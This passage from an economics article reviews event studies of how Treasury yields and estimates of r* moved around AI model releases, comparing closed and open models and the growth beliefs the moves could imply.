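Dropping any single release changes the results little, and the pattern remains at longer maturities after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But the results lose statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of releases are dropped. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a lasting response, which is surprising if investors learned a great deal about the future of AI from the releases.

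### What the fall would mean for expected growth

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to translate the fall in yields into beliefs. With a γ of 2, the model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Investors may instead have come to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely. The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also changed, which suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, though the change was only marginally significant. Greater uncertainty about growth plays almost no role in the model.

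Over all 30 releases, the total fall in yields implies a cut in expected growth of 1.47 points a year. That is hard to believe, since it is more than half of the 2.5 percent growth that the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues still expected in the late 2040s. With a lower γ, the same fall in yields implies an even larger cut, of 2.9 points if γ is 1 and 5.9 points if γ is 0.5. The 5.9-point cut is more than twice the growth that anyone in the mainstream expected beforehand.

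So if γ is in the range of the historical estimates, lower expected growth for the whole economy is a poor explanation for the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi call their figures surprisingly large and turn to other models, such as those of Maresca and Caballero, in which yields can fall even if investors expect faster growth. We can't tell from the bond data which model is right.

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth makes US debt safer, which could also explain the fall in yields. Tax revenue would rise much more than government spending, and in The Two Cents they calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4 percent, and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. If this were why yields fell, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but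 Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance. The benefits might build up over thirty years, too slowly to show in that price, but five-year yields fell as well. Part of the fiscal effect also comes from lower expected inflation, which would not reduce the yield on inflation-linked bonds.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost all the models in that sample were closed, meaning the company kept the trained model on its own servers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama and releases by Mistral and Alibaba. The larger sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between late 2022 and August 2025.

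From three weeks before a release to three weeks after it, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points for the median closed release and rose by about 10 for the median open one. For all releases together, the change was close to zero. The pattern was similar but weaker for inflation-linked bonds.

The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is more robust.

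Investors may think that open models spread the gains from AI more widely, in which case more people would expect to be richer and the usual link between growth and yields would apply. Firms may also borrow more to run open models on their own computers. But the two groups differ in other ways, since closed models are usually more advanced and many open ones come from Chinese companies. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the response by a model's performance or, among open models, by whether its developer was Chinese.

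Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on that distinction. The two studies use different samples, and Andrews and Farboodi report that their results hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, another developer of open models. Still, the findings come from a few dozen events and differ depending on which companies a researcher includes, so it is too early to say that AI progress lowers yields.

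### Three-day windows

Long windows include a lot of news unrelated to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (August 2026) therefore looked only at the day before each release, the day itself and the day after, for 26 of the same releases up to September 2025. They estimated the natural rate of interest, or r*, from bond prices with four models, all of which remove the extra yield that investors demand for holding long bonds.

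All four estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point or a little more from their lows in 2020 or 2021, with most of the increase between 2021 and 2023. But in the windows around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. These declines were spread fairly evenly over the releases. They were statistically significant for three of the four estimates, though for two of those only at the 10 percent level.

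The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell much more in the same windows, by almost a percentage point in total, so most of its fall must reflect something other than r*, such as lower expected rates in the next few years or a smaller premium for holding long bonds. The Ramsey rule is about expected real rates, so the smaller fall in r* is the better guide to what investors believe about long-run growth. The fall in r* also counts against the fiscal explanation, which works mainly through the premium and expected inflation.

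Christensen and Rudebusch also tried other explanations for the rise in r*. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of it. In the days around Federal Reserve meetings, r* fell by 6 to 39 basis points, so investors do not seem to have waited for the Fed to help them interpret AI before reacting to it. Most of the increase remains unexplained. Since r* appears to have risen in many countries, Christensen and Rudebusch suspect global causes, such as changes in saving and investment or growing barriers to international finance.

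Their method would miss some of AI's influence. Investors may learn more from company earnings, rumours and the gradual spread of AI through the economy than from the release of a new model. If so, the effect would show up on days without a release, mixed with everything else that moves yields.

### What a change of ten basis points can show

Suppose yields had risen by 10 basis points after a release. If γ is 1, investors may have raised their forecast of average growth over the life of the bond by 0.1 points. If γ is 0.2, they may have raised it by 0.5 points. Or faster expected growth may have added 50 basis points while extra saving by worried workers took off 40. All three produce the same change in yields, so we can't infer γ from that change alone.

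To estimate γ this way, researchers would need to know investors' growth forecasts before and after each release. Metaculus gives only the expected date of general AI, and the survey by Karger and colleagues showed how much people disagree about the effect of very capable AI on growth.

Yields can also respond little to a new AI model even when investors expect AI to bring enormous growth, because yields react only to surprises. If investors already expect a better model every few months, a release that arrives on schedule should not move yields. Even a surprise would have a limited effect if investors still saw such growth as only a possibility. Under the ceiling formula, raising the probability of explosive growth from 10 to 11 percent would add less than 4 basis points to a thirty-year yield.

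Changes that small are hard to detect. Judging by Christensen and Rudebusch's standard errors, the ten-year inflation-linked yield typically moved by nearly 6 basis points a day in their AI windows. Over the sixty trading days of Andrews and Farboodi's longer window, random movements of that size add up to about 45 basis points. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce the noise to about 8 basis points.

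But the windows overlap. Thirty windows add up to about 1,800 trading days, and the whole period has only about 800, so the average day falls in more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that assumes every release has the same effect and that the effects of overlapping releases add up. They acknowledge that this solution is imperfect.

The direction yields move after AI news is more informative than the size of the move. If yields repeatedly fell after good news, that would mean investors don't connect AI progress with their own future consumption, or that other forces outweigh the effect of that connection on yields. So far, there is moderate evidence that yields fall after releases of closed models, but no evidence that they fall after AI releases as a whole.

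### How the changes compare with the predictions

The table shows how much the thirty-year yield would have risen if investors had expected no extra growth from AI in November 2022 and had then formed one of the beliefs below in equal steps over the 30 releases. The ranges are for a γ of 0.2 to 1, and the faster growth is assumed to last throughout the second half of the bond's life.

| What investors come to believe | Total rise (basis points) | Average rise per release (basis points) |
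|---|---|---|
| Growth of 30% is certain | 280 to 1,400 | 9 to 47 |
| Growth of 20% is certain | 180 to 900 | 6 to 30 |
| Growth of 4.5% is certain | 25 to 125 | 1 to 4 |
| Growth of 30% has a 20% chance | 40 to 73 | 1 to 2 |

Andrews and Farboodi's average of about −10 basis points is far from the upper end of the first two rows. It also fits poorly with the lower end, though noise of 8 basis points or more makes that comparison less certain. The last two rows predict changes of 1 to 4 basis points per release, which none of these studies could reliably distinguish from zero. Investors could therefore have come to take explosive growth quite seriously over these three years without an event study detecting it.

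The thirty-year yield rose by 1.1 percentage points overall from November 2022 to May 2026. Belief in a one in five chance of 30 percent growth would add 0.4 to 0.73 points, so it could account for part of the rise. But inflation, government borrowing and monetary policy could account for all of it.

If γ is 0.2, certainty of 20 percent growth would raise the thirty-year yield by 1.8 percentage points. The actual rise may be close to that if the thirty-year yield has followed the ten-year yield upwards since May. But AI would then have to explain almost all of the rise, even though real yields fell around the main AI releases and rose in November 2026 while AI shares were falling.

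If γ is 1, the same belief would add 9 points. Other forces would have had to lower the thirty-year yield by nearly 8 points between November 2022 and May 2026 to hide a rise of that size. The largest fall in the official series, which begins in 2010, was 2.6 points over more than eleven years.
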